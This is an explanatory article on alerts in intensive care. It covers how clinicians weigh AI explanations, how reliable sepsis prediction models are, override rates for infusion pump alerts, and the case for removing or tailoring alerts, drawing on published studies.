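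Defenders of interpretable models also argue that a highly accurate system may do less good than a slightly less accurate one if the clinicians treating the patient ignore or misunderstand it. Experiments with clinicians have to settle this, because it is a claim about their behaviour. The same concern applies to a reliability figure, which clinicians could misread as easily as a bar chart.

### Two explanations of one prediction

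When explanation methods give different reasons for the same alert, a clinician has no obvious way to choose between them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care what they would do, in online interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. The clinicians looked at a prototype screen for a model that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning system.

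The researchers presented two scenarios built from real hospital data. In each, the model had correctly predicted that the patient would deteriorate, and two explanation methods each listed three main factors behind the prediction. For the first patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For the second patient, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

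The conflict did not greatly concern the participants, as long as the prediction was accurate. Six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient. Three participants observed that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. But three wanted designers to leave out ambiguous factors. A senior doctor who made both points said that information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain".

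A neonatal doctor preferred one method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a problem for the case for giving reasons, because an explanation can't correct clinicians' mistakes if they accept whichever one agrees with them. However, four participants said that a plausible explanation might either challenge or confirm their view.

Both predictions in the study were correct, so it cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help a clinician notice a wrong prediction. It also recorded what people said in an interview rather than what they did on a ward.

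The interviews offer some support for showing a track record. Eleven participants said their trust would grow with repeated use and consistent results, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new. One doctor would trust a system more quickly after seeing proof that it outperformed all the clinicians in a similar hospital. Six participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased.

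### How many alerts are correct

The most useful single figure for a clinician is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags; specificity, the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not alert; and prevalence, the share of checks in which the condition is present.

Take a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose that one check in 100 involves a true case. In 10,000 checks there are 100 true cases, and the system flags 80 of them. There are also 9,900 checks without the condition, and the system wrongly flags 5% of those, or 495. Of the 575 alerts, 80 are correct:

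80 ÷ (80 + 495) = 13.9%

About one alert in seven is therefore correct, even though the system's specifications sound excellent. Changing one number at a time shows which ones affect the result most.

| True cases per 100 checks | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 17% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 95% | 64% |
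| 0.1 | 80% | 95% | 1.6% |

Catching every case barely improves an alert's reliability, because the false alerts come from the much larger group of patients without the condition. The same software's alerts can be right two times in three on a unit where the condition is common and almost always wrong on a unit where it is rare. A reliability figure from the manufacturer or another hospital may therefore mislead clinicians.

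An alert with a positive predictive value of 14% can still be useful, because it has raised the chance of a true case from 1% to 14%. With about six false alerts for each true one, a response is worthwhile if missing a true case would be more than about six times as bad as making that response needlessly. For sepsis, a two-minute look at the patient is easily worthwhile, but starting several powerful antibiotics may not be.

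For the invented noradrenaline error, the hospital could calculate a similar figure by comparing entries in the pump's log with the prescriptions. The log alone would not be enough. Suppose 400 entries triggered the same soft-limit warning last year, and nurses changed the dose after 60 of them. This would not mean that 15% of the warnings caught an error, because a nurse may change a correct dose just to clear the warning, or override a warning about a wrong one. Even the true figure would only give the nurse a reason to check, whereas a message that 1.0 is ten times the order would identify the mistake. Reliability figures are more useful for learned predictions, because the clinician often has no prescription or other record to check them against.

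### What a track record would contain

A positive predictive value is an average over every alert above the threshold. Clinicians would see the same figure for a patient barely above the threshold as for one far above it, though the two patients' risks may differ greatly. The screen could instead show the risk for each patient's own score, but only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk develop the condition.

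Many scores that look like percentages are not calibrated. Epic, a US supplier of electronic patient records, sells a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They tested the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits and found that its positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at high scores that few patients reached. A doctor who read 60 as a probability would overestimate the patient's risk.

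Uncertainty differs from risk. Two patients may both have a predicted risk of 30%, one with a plausible range of 25% to 35% and the other with a range of 5% to 70%, perhaps because the model was trained on few similar patients. A clinician can act on the first prediction, but the second is mostly a reason to order more tests. A doctor in the Australian study asked for "shades of confidence". Rahman and colleagues did not test such a display, but they cite earlier research in which people trusted a system more when it displayed higher confidence.

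An invented sepsis alert with these elements might read:

> Risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours: 14% (plausible range 8 to 22%). On this unit last year, 1 in 7 alerts was correct. Less reliable over age 69. No lactate result since 04:00.

Each part gives different information, and a nurse can act on the last part at once by sending a blood sample. The alert also has to specify a condition and a period, because "correct" has no meaning without them. The length is a drawback, and seven of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be short and optional. A hospital could keep the risk and the missing result on the main screen and show the rest when the clinician clicks for it.

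### Sepsis alerts as a test case

Sepsis prediction shows that validation can reveal how reliable an alert is, but is hard to do well. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it. Chance alone would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. At the threshold used in the study, the model identified a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

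Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, this was partly because the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The researchers considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise to matter to patients. Later tests also gave poor results on average, with a combined AUROC of 0.65 across three studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Results differed so much between sites that this average is of little use for judging the tool at any one hospital.

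The first model also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may give the doctor no new information. Dutta and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 after researchers excluded predictions made once treatment had begun. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, argues that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion rather than the patient's physiology. It adds that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. Researchers validating the model found this fault only when they compared the time of each prediction with the time of treatment. A list of the model's inputs would have given them a good reason to make that comparison.

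TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University, did better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system identified 82% of sepsis cases. At the hospital where the paper's interviews took place, the developers had followed clinicians' advice and set the software to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

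The 2022 study of patient outcomes with TREWS found lower mortality among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. The study was prospective, but it did not randomly assign patients to early or late confirmation. Patients with more obvious or more treatable sepsis may have received faster attention, and busy staff may have delayed both confirmation and other care. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the randomised trials doctors expect for a drug.

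*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies measured outcomes. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60% when they did not.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is considerably more accurate, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old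 one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version went on to develop sepsis. The required threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so the same score meant different things in different hospitals.

How evaluators count alerts changes the result even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted the same alerts in two ways. They used 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston and did not adjust the sepsis model to local patients. First they judged each hospitalisation once, by its highest score. They looked only at the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but at the whole stay for the others. Counted this way, 14.5% of alerts were correct.

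They then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Only about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hourly count is closer to what a clinician who sees repeated alerts experiences, though it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false. The 14.5% and 4% figures are both accurate, so if a display didn't show how alerts were counted, its designers could use whichever figure looked better.

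The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared three standard definitions at one health system. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alerts, 11.4% of alerts were correct under the definition used to train the model, and 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two. The model performed worst in intensive care, where almost every patient has abnormal readings and it has more trouble telling patients apart. Its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.76 in intensive care units, compared with 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.90 in emergency departments.

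### The patient in the bed

The main objection to relying on a track record is that it describes a group, while the clinician has to treat one patient. An alert that is right for one patient in seven overall may be right much more or less often for 80-year-olds with kidney failure. Advocates reply that the hospital can report results for smaller groups. Tuttle and colleagues did this for age and found striking differences.

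| Age group | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

An alert should carry more weight in a young patient than in an old one, even though sepsis is ten times as common in the old. But the model missed about two thirds of the cases in young patients, so a doctor who already suspects sepsis in a 25-year-old should not be much reassured by the lack of an alert. The share of correct alerts differed little by race, however, ranging from 13% to 17%.

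The reply is limited because smaller groups give less certain figures. The model caught 19 of the 54 sepsis cases in the youngest group, a sensitivity of 35%, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. Narrowing the group to young patients with kidney failure might leave two or three cases. Every patient also belongs to many groups, by age, illness, ward and treatment, and the figures for those groups may conflict.

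The other reply is that software should abstain, or give no score, when its inputs are missing or unlike those in its training data. Epic recommends a simple version of this for its second model, advising hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, because they are unreliable. Displaying "No reliable score: blood count missing" would be more honest than displaying a number, and staff would know how to get a reliable score.

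Abstention leaves some patients without a warning, and they may be the ones who need it soonest. Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis because they met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count. At the University of Michigan, which had the highest share of exclusions, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, but only about 42% if the excluded patients count as missed. A fair track record would therefore report how often the system abstained, as well as how often it was right when it did not abstain.

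To abstain, the software must also detect that an input is bad. It can detect a missing blood count or an impossible heart rate, but the false reading from the arterial line at 14:05 is an ordinary blood pressure for a patient in shock. No reliability figure would reveal the mistake, so there is reason for even a well-validated system to display the inputs it used.

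## The view that most alerts should be removed, not explained

People who want fewer alerts argue that every alert takes some of an intensive care nurse's limited attention, whether or not it is right. If one sepsis alert in seven is correct, the other six each take a clinician away from something else. Nurses also learn from experience how seriously to take a warning. If the dose was correct forty-nine of the last fifty times the warning appeared, they will press "yes" before they finish reading it, so better wording will not help. On this view, the hospital should first remove the messages that rarely matter. The few that remain will usually be right, and staff will stop and check when they see one, whether or not it gives a reason.

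Nurses also have to spend time reading the reason for every alert, but the reason can change the outcome only when they are about to make a mistake. Suppose the invented soft limit for noradrenaline produces 30 warnings a week on one unit, and one of them catches a mistake. Adding a sentence to each warning gives the nurses 30 sentences to read, 29 of them about correct doses. If the hospital raises the limit and 20 of the warnings disappear, the nurses save time and lose nothing, as long as the warning that caught the mistake is not one of the 20. Most of the disagreement about removing alerts is over whether useful warnings would be lost too.

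### Distrust and overload

Alert fatigue can come from learned distrust or from overload. Distrust depends on the share of alerts that were wrong, so a nurse who sees only three a day can develop it if all three are always false. Overload depends on the number of alerts and would occur even if every one were correct. *Critical Care Nurses' Practices in Clinical Alarm Management* similarly separates alarm fatigue caused by repeated false signals from problems such as understaffing.

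Nurses report distrust of alarms, and there is some evidence of distrust in how prescribers behave. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, found that 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians thought frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 584 prescribers who received warnings about drugs and kidney function over three years. Those who received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, and the rest overrode 70% on average. Reviewers considered only 29% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, so many of the ignored warnings deserved attention. The higher override rate among doctors who received more alerts is consistent with learned distrust, but those doctors may also have been the busiest.

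*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers one neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. Nurses there overrode 71.4% of pump alerts in 2014 and 76.4% in 2016, although the hospital made no significant change to the pumps' limits or its policy. Only about 4% of infusion starts produced an alert, so the pump alerts alone are unlikely to have overloaded anyone. The rise is small, however, and two years is a short time to detect a trend.

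In one study, few pump alarms, such as those for a blocked line, were correct. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical Alarms in Intensive Care Units*, observed one randomly chosen bed out of 56 for an hour at a time. Over 48 hours they counted 2,184 alarms from all devices, or 45.5 an hour for each patient, and classed 63.8% as false. Mamdani and colleagues, who cite this study, report that pumps produced 9.6% of the alarms and that only 7.6% of the pump alarms were correct, or about 16 out of 210, compared with 36.2% for all devices together. The share of intensive care alarms found to be valid varies greatly between other studies. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one in which 70.8% were valid and another in which only 16.9% were.

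None of these figures measures the reliability of dose warnings. But the same machine produces both alarms and dose warnings, and a nurse who has silenced a dozen false alarms may well expect a dose warning to be false too. Mamdani's panel agreed unanimously that the top workflow priority was a way to trigger only clinically meaningful alarms.

The evidence for overload is mostly about time. *Evaluation of interruptions during IV smart pump medication administration* reports on 100 medication tasks in intensive care, in which alerts and alarms took up 24.5% of the nurses' time. Other interruptions, such as colleagues and phone calls, affected 44 of the tasks. The study does not show that nurses missed important alerts or alarms because of the load. Prediction software could add to the load. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*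 evaluated a score that warns of low blood pressure in patients on a kidney machine. It produced more than 41 alarms an hour, and a high proportion were not followed by low blood pressure.

Overload and distrust also need different remedies. More nurses would reduce overload but would not make anyone trust a bad alert. More accurate alerts would build trust, but they would not save time if there were just as many of them. Removing irrelevant alerts helps with both problems, which is a large part of its appeal.

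### Alerts in 13.7 million infusions

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, September 2026) reports figures from 90 institutions that used the same pump platform. Nurses ran 96% of 13.7 million infusions using the drug library, and these infusions produced an average of 33.3 alerts per 100. Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts that the pump allowed them to override.

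| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 library infusions | Share overridden | Share of all reprogramming events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Step change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Step-change alerts were the most common and had the least effect. Nurses changed the programming after about one in 46 of them, compared with one in 16 soft-limit alerts. People who want fewer alerts have these numbers in mind.

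The last column does not show how many errors the alerts prevented. Souza and colleagues count every reprogramming event as a "good catch", and they count every hard-limit alert as one too, because the nurse cannot continue with that dose inside the library. A nurse who typed a high dose on purpose, met the hard limit and then ran the drug outside the library would still add one good catch to the total. With hard limits included, there was one good catch for every 34.5 infusions. Without them, nurses changed an entry after an alert about once in 97 infusions, and the data do not show how many of the original entries were wrong.

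All seven authors work for Baxter, which sells infusion pumps. The company has an interest in defining a catch generously but no obvious interest in reporting that customers dismiss nearly all of its warnings, so the override rate is the more credible figure. The records run from January 2014 to September 2020, and hospitals may have changed their limits since then.

Hospitals that used the drug library for at least 95% of infusions had 32.3 alerts per 100 infusions, compared with 36.8 at other hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Persuading nurses to use the library is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of excess alerts. Alert rates varied considerably between hospitals with similar library use, which suggests that the choice of limits strongly affects them.

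### One alert for every three infusions, or one for every 48

One infusion can produce many alerts, so dividing alerts by infusions does not give the share of infusions that had an alert. Souza and colleagues used this calculation to say that about a third of infusions generated alerts. In the Cincinnati newborn unit, 264,470 infusions produced 15,720 alerts, or 5.9 per 100 infusions, but only 2.5% of infusions had any alert. In one month, a single patient accounted for 827 alerts on two drugs, three quarters of the unit's total. Repeated alerts were concentrated among patients who needed unusually high doses, most often at the end of life, when doctors had greatly increased their painkillers and sedatives.

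*Quantifying the Impact of Infusion Alerts and Alarms on Nursing Workflows* (Yu, Obuseh and DeLaurentis, 2021) studied pumps in four hospitals and found at least one alert in every 48 infusions, or about 2 per 100, a sixteenth of the Baxter figure.

Part of the gap may come from step-change alerts, which Baxter advertises as unique to its pumps. If the four hospitals used another make, the comparable Baxter figure would be the 13 hard- and soft-limit alerts per 100 infusions. Another part may come from the method of counting. If those 13 alerts clustered as alerts did in Cincinnati, they would have come from five or six infusions in every 100. These two rough adjustments reduce the gap from sixteenfold to less than threefold. Different limits and drug mixtures could easily account for the rest.

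The rate in intensive care can be well above either figure. In the five Bogotá units, Narváez-Martínez and colleagues counted 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks in 23,609 library infusions, or 66 events per 100 infusions. A hospital has to count its own alerts to know how many its nurses face.

### Right and wrong overrides

An override rate of 96.4% is not enough to conclude that the nurses or the software failed, because an override may be right. The pump's log does not record which overrides were right, so somebody has to compare the alerts with patients' charts.

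*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined overridden dose warnings in six adult intensive care units in Boston. The prescribing software warned doctors when a dose was at least 5% above the recommended daily maximum. Doctors overrode 93% of 1,525 warnings. A pharmacist and a research assistant reviewed 1,418 of the overrides and judged 88.8% appropriate. For continuous infusions, the closest comparison with a pump, they judged 426 of 429 overrides appropriate. Many of those infusions followed the hospital's own guidelines, but the software relied on a commercial database that nobody had adapted to intensive care.

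The wrong overrides appeared more dangerous. One adverse drug event occurred among the 20 doses that patients received after a wrong override (5.0 per 100), and ten occurred among the 791 after an appropriate one (1.3 per 100). These counts are small, and if the 11 events fell at random among all 811 doses, at least one would land in the group of 20 about a quarter of the time. In a related study by members of the same team, wrong overrides were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm, according to CRICO, a malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals. The researchers recommended suppressing alerts that doctors appropriately override.

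Reviewers do not always find that overrides are mostly right. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compiled 23 studies, four of them from intensive care. The results of those four, where they covered the same type of alert, differ widely:

| Subject of the alert | Overrides judged appropriate in each intensive care study |
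|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83%, 83%, 94% |
| Drug interaction | 0%, 82%, 84% |
| Dose | 44%, 85%, 89% |
| Kidney function | 27%, 88% |
| Patient's age | 14%, 57% |

Differences in doctors' judgement are unlikely to explain the whole range from 0% to 84%, so much of it must come from the alerts each team selected and the standard it applied. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for an override, and reviewers often accept it. In intensive care it is nearly always true, since staff monitor every patient. A strict reviewer could require a particular blood test instead and reach a very different figure.

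Accepted alerts are also hard to interpret. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes doctors who appeared to accept an alert but then placed the same order again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A nurse may likewise cancel an infusion after a pump warning and restart it outside the drug library, where no further warning will appear.

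The Boston results still support removing many dose alerts, at least for continuous infusions. However, they concern alerts shown to doctors ordering on a computer, who usually intend the high doses they order. A nurse programming a pump is copying a dose that somebody else chose, so a larger share of the pump's alerts may be caused by entry mistakes.

### Removing interaction alerts in nine Dutch units

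The best test of removing alerts is SIMPLIFY, a Dutch trial of alerts about dangerous drug combinations. The standard Dutch drug interaction database was written for outpatients. Intensive care patients are more vulnerable to interactions, but staff watch them continuously and can accept some combinations that would be unsafe at home. *Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken*, a German-language review (Bellmann and Weiler, 2024), cites research in which experts considered only half of the potential interactions in intensive care clinically relevant.

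*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for the trial. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists would rate the interactions, first by questionnaire and then at a meeting. The software would keep an alert if doctors should always avoid the combination, or if the combination required monitoring beyond the unit's routine. It would suppress the other alerts the panel had assessed and leave warnings about duplicate orders unchanged.

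The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts under the old arrangement and the units switch to the new one in random order. This lets the researchers compare each unit with its own past and with units that have not yet switched. They chose this design partly because they thought it unethical to take interaction alerts away from units that already relied on them.

*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of 9,887 patients in nine units, 4,353 treated before the switch to tailored alerts and 5,534 after it. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it, a fall of 26%. After adjustment for differences between units and between patients, the fall was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

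The trial gives good evidence that a short list of high-risk alerts changes what doctors prescribe. It is weaker evidence for removing alerts, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand and so gained them in the trial. The other five units lost the alerts that the panel rejected, and the 12% figure combines both groups. Prescribers also received training on the new system, which may have made them more careful. The main outcome was the number of risky combinations that patients received, which does not directly measure harm.

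SIMPLIFY did not compare alerts with and without explanations. The Dutch database summarizes how each interaction works and gives advice on managing it, so reasons were available for its alerts. A short list with reasons may or may not do better than one without them.

A study of primary care suggests that choosing alerts carefully does not guarantee that doctors will heed them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from software that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often and judged about a third of those overrides inappropriate.

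### Whether better reasons would change the response

Some critics go further and argue that a lack of explanation cannot be the problem. Pump alerts already give a reason by showing the limit that the dose has crossed, and nurses still override nearly all of them.

This inference fails because the limit alone does not explain why the committee chose it or what slip is likely. The override rate shows that stating the limit has little effect, but not whether naming the likely slip would help, because the pumps in the benchmark did not do so. Poly and colleagues, who reviewed the same kind of override data, recommend explaining the rationale for alerts as well as choosing alerts better.

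A sounder argument for removing most alerts is that better explanations can improve responses only to the minority of warnings that concern real mistakes. When a patient in shock needs noradrenaline above the soft limit, the nurse should override the warning however well it is explained. If 95 in 100 soft-limit warnings were about correct doses, even ideal explanations could not bring the override rate below 95%, and nurses would read 95 unnecessary explanations for every 5 that could help.

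A system from Utah shows that an alert can work with almost no explanation. Its designers were responding to disappointing results with early smart pumps. A controlled trial in critically ill patients, published in 2005, had found no significant difference in the rate or severity of adverse drug events with the pumps. In *Enhanced Notification of Infusion Pump Programming Errors* (2010), Evans, Carlson and colleagues point out that nurses could bypass the pumps' drug library and override soft alerts, and cite findings that nurses used the library only 31% to 75% of the time.

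Evans and colleagues instead connected ordinary pumps to the electronic record. A computer at each bed checked the pumps every second and sent any new rate to a central server, which compared it with limits for 23 high-risk drugs, including separate limits for starting doses and for changes. If a rate broke a limit, the software waited 30 seconds so that the nurse could notice and correct the mistake. After that, every computer screen in the unit flashed blue and black. The alert showed the room and pump numbers, but not the drug, dose or limit, in characters large enough to read from 20 feet away.

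Over 22.5 months in a 24-bed unit, the system produced 970 alerts from 25,040 pump doses, about 1.4 a day. A pharmacist followed up each alert and judged that 137, or 14%, had prevented potential harm. In 135 of those cases staff corrected the pump at the time, and in the other two the nurse overrode the alert but changed the dose within minutes. In a typical case, a nurse meant to reduce fentanyl to 75 micrograms an hour but set the pump to 75 millilitres an hour, or 750 micrograms an hour. Several nurses and a pharmacist responded to the flashing screens, and the patient received only 8.5 micrograms too much.

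The result fits the view that a rare alert needs no reason. But a warning that the whole unit can see is also hard to ignore, and colleagues arrive to help. The 30-second delay also prevented an alert when a nurse corrected a slip at once, though Evans and colleagues could not report how often this happened. The study had no comparison group, and one pharmacist classified the outcomes. It shows that nurses can respond well to an unexplained alert under these conditions, but not whether they would respond as well to a private message on the pump.

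Hospitals also have less need to choose between better reasons and fewer alerts once the pump software has access to the patient's record. The software must compare the nurse's entry with the order to warn that 1.0 is ten times the order. The same comparison would allow it to skip the alert when a doctor has ordered 0.6 and the nurse enters 0.6, even though the soft limit is 0.5. Linking the pump to the order therefore makes it possible both to give better reasons and to justify removing most of the alerts that do not need them. Hospitals without this link have to adjust the limits themselves.

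### The rare alert that matters

Hospitals usually choose which alerts to remove by finding the ones staff nearly always override. This method is seriously flawed because an override looks the same in the log whether the dose was correct or dangerously wrong. In Boston, 15 of the 1,418 overrides followed apparent data-entry errors, including an extra zero at the end of a dose. A committee that counted overrides would have taken those 15 as further evidence that the alerts were useless.

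A committee can also draw the wrong conclusion from a small number of alerts. In Utah, fentanyl produced 129 alerts, 92 of which prevented potential harm. Noradrenaline produced 27, none of which did. That is too few to justify ending noradrenaline checks, because the true share of useful alerts could plausibly be as high as one in ten. The Bogotá units, which used a different pump and different limits, blocked a plainly mistaken noradrenaline entry of 280 mcg/kg/min.

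Step-change alerts are the hardest to decide whether to remove. They have the highest override rate in the Baxter data, which makes them obvious candidates for removal, but in Utah 104 of the 137 useful alerts concerned a change to a running infusion rather than its starting dose. Without any checks on rate changes, the system would have missed three quarters of the serious errors it caught.

Adjusting the threshold is safer than removing the check. In the invented noradrenaline case, suppose the step-change alert appears whenever the dose rises by more than 50%. A nurse who doubles the dose from 0.1 to 0.2 for a patient whose blood pressure is falling gets a warning, and will get another at the next doubling. If the hospital raises the threshold to 300%, those warnings disappear, while the slip from 0.1 to 1.0, a 900% increase, still triggers one. However, a slip from 0.1 to 0.4 no longer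 does.

The same hospital would do worse by raising its soft limit. If the committee noticed that nurses override nearly every warning between 0.5 and 1.0 and raised the limit to 1.0, the tenfold error in the example, an entry of exactly 1.0, would no longer exceed it. The step-change check would not catch the error on a new infusion either, so the patient would receive the overdose without an alert.

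Some adjustments take very little work. The Utah system at first alerted when a nurse raised dopamine by 5 mcg/kg/min or more, but the heart specialists always raised it by exactly 5. Changing the rule to "more than 5" reduced these false alerts. In Cincinnati, 5,358 of the 15,720 alerts warned that a dose was below the soft minimum. Melton and colleagues considered such warnings unlikely to prevent much harm, though an unintended low dose of noradrenaline can be dangerous. They also found that drugs such as morphine triggered alerts at doses only 20% above the soft maximum.

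Clustered alerts need a different remedy, because widening the limit for everyone would remove protection from other patients to spare one nurse. Mamdani and colleagues suggest wider limits for defined groups of patients who often need unusual doses, and narrower limits for the rest. A simpler option would be to let a doctor and nurse confirm a high dose once for a particular patient. The pump would then alert again only if the dose rose well above the confirmed level. The pumps Melton and colleagues studied could not make such exceptions.

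Before changing a limit, a hospital can test the proposed value on last year's entries and list the alerts that would have disappeared. Staff should then check a sample of these alerts against the prescriptions, including alerts that nurses overrode. This takes more work than counting overrides, but it is the only way to find the errors that nobody corrected.

### Hard limits and the ways around them

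Hard limits fit the case for fewer alerts well because they are rare and a nurse cannot dismiss one out of habit. In Cincinnati, hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum over three years, some at many times the permitted dose. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of these and found that 15 were genuine discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster. Filling it at the normal rate could take an hour, and nurses caring for an unstable newborn did not want to wait.

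A hard limit set too low pushes clinicians into workarounds. A patient in extreme shock may need noradrenaline at 0.9 mcg/kg/min on a unit with a hard limit of 0.8, as in Bogotá. The nurse can request a change to the library, which will take far too long, or run the drug as a basic infusion outside the library. The workaround leaves one of the sickest patients on the unit without the library's protection, and that patient will probably need several more dose changes that night.

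The midazolam figures from Bogotá may reflect this kind of conflict. The units had a hard limit of 15 mg an hour for this sedative, and the pumps recorded 735 blocks but only 591 infusions. Nurses overrode just 17 soft-limit warnings for the drug. Some of the blocked entries were surely mistakes, since one was for 200 mg an hour. But slips alone are unlikely to explain why there were more blocks than infusions. Nurses may have been trying repeatedly to give doses that the doctors wanted. A third of all infusions in these units ran outside the library, though the study did not establish whether hard limits were a cause.

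One solution is to use the two kinds of limit for different purposes. Wong and colleagues describe a study in which two physicians set two limits for each of the 100 drugs most commonly prescribed at the researchers' hospital. The "warning" limit was the highest single dose that a doctor might reasonably prescribe, and the "disallow" limit was the highest dose acceptable in any circumstances. The researchers then compared both limits with a year of prescriptions. For noradrenaline, this approach would set the hard limit above any dose that a patient in extreme shock could need, but the limit would still stop an entry of 10 or 280.

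That leaves the soft limit to catch the hypothetical nurse's entry of 1.0. The dose is wrong for this patient, but a fixed hard limit that blocked it would also block it for the few patients who need it. The hospital can show the soft warning less often so that nurses take it more seriously, compare the entry with the order, or do both.

The hospital should also check what happens after each hard-limit block. If the same pump starts a basic infusion at a similar rate within a few minutes, the nurse has probably bypassed the limit. The log doesn't record the drug's name for a basic infusion, so a pharmacist has to confirm this by checking the patient's chart or asking the nurse.

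## The view that software should support reasoning instead of giving a verdict

A dose limit can only allow, question or block what a nurse enters, but many decisions in intensive care involve more than one dose. Suppose the patient in the noradrenaline example is receiving the right dose, 0.1 mcg/kg/min, and the blood pressure falls again during the night. The doctor could raise the noradrenaline, give fluid, add another vasopressor, or try one of these now and another in an hour. If software displays "Increase noradrenaline to 0.2", a doctor who agrees learns little, and one who prefers another plan gets no help with that plan.

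People who hold this view want software to help the doctor form a plan. They argue that experts rarely accept or reject a treatment recommendation whole, because it combines a drug, a dose and a time, and an expert may object to only one of them. A recommendation can also fix the doctor's attention on one option before they have thought of the others. Explaining the recommendation does not solve this, because the explanation gives reasons only for the software's choice. They think the software should instead present the evidence for and against each option and its likely consequences, suggest alternatives the doctor may have missed, and leave the choice to the doctor, who is responsible for it.

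### Programs that critique a doctor's plan

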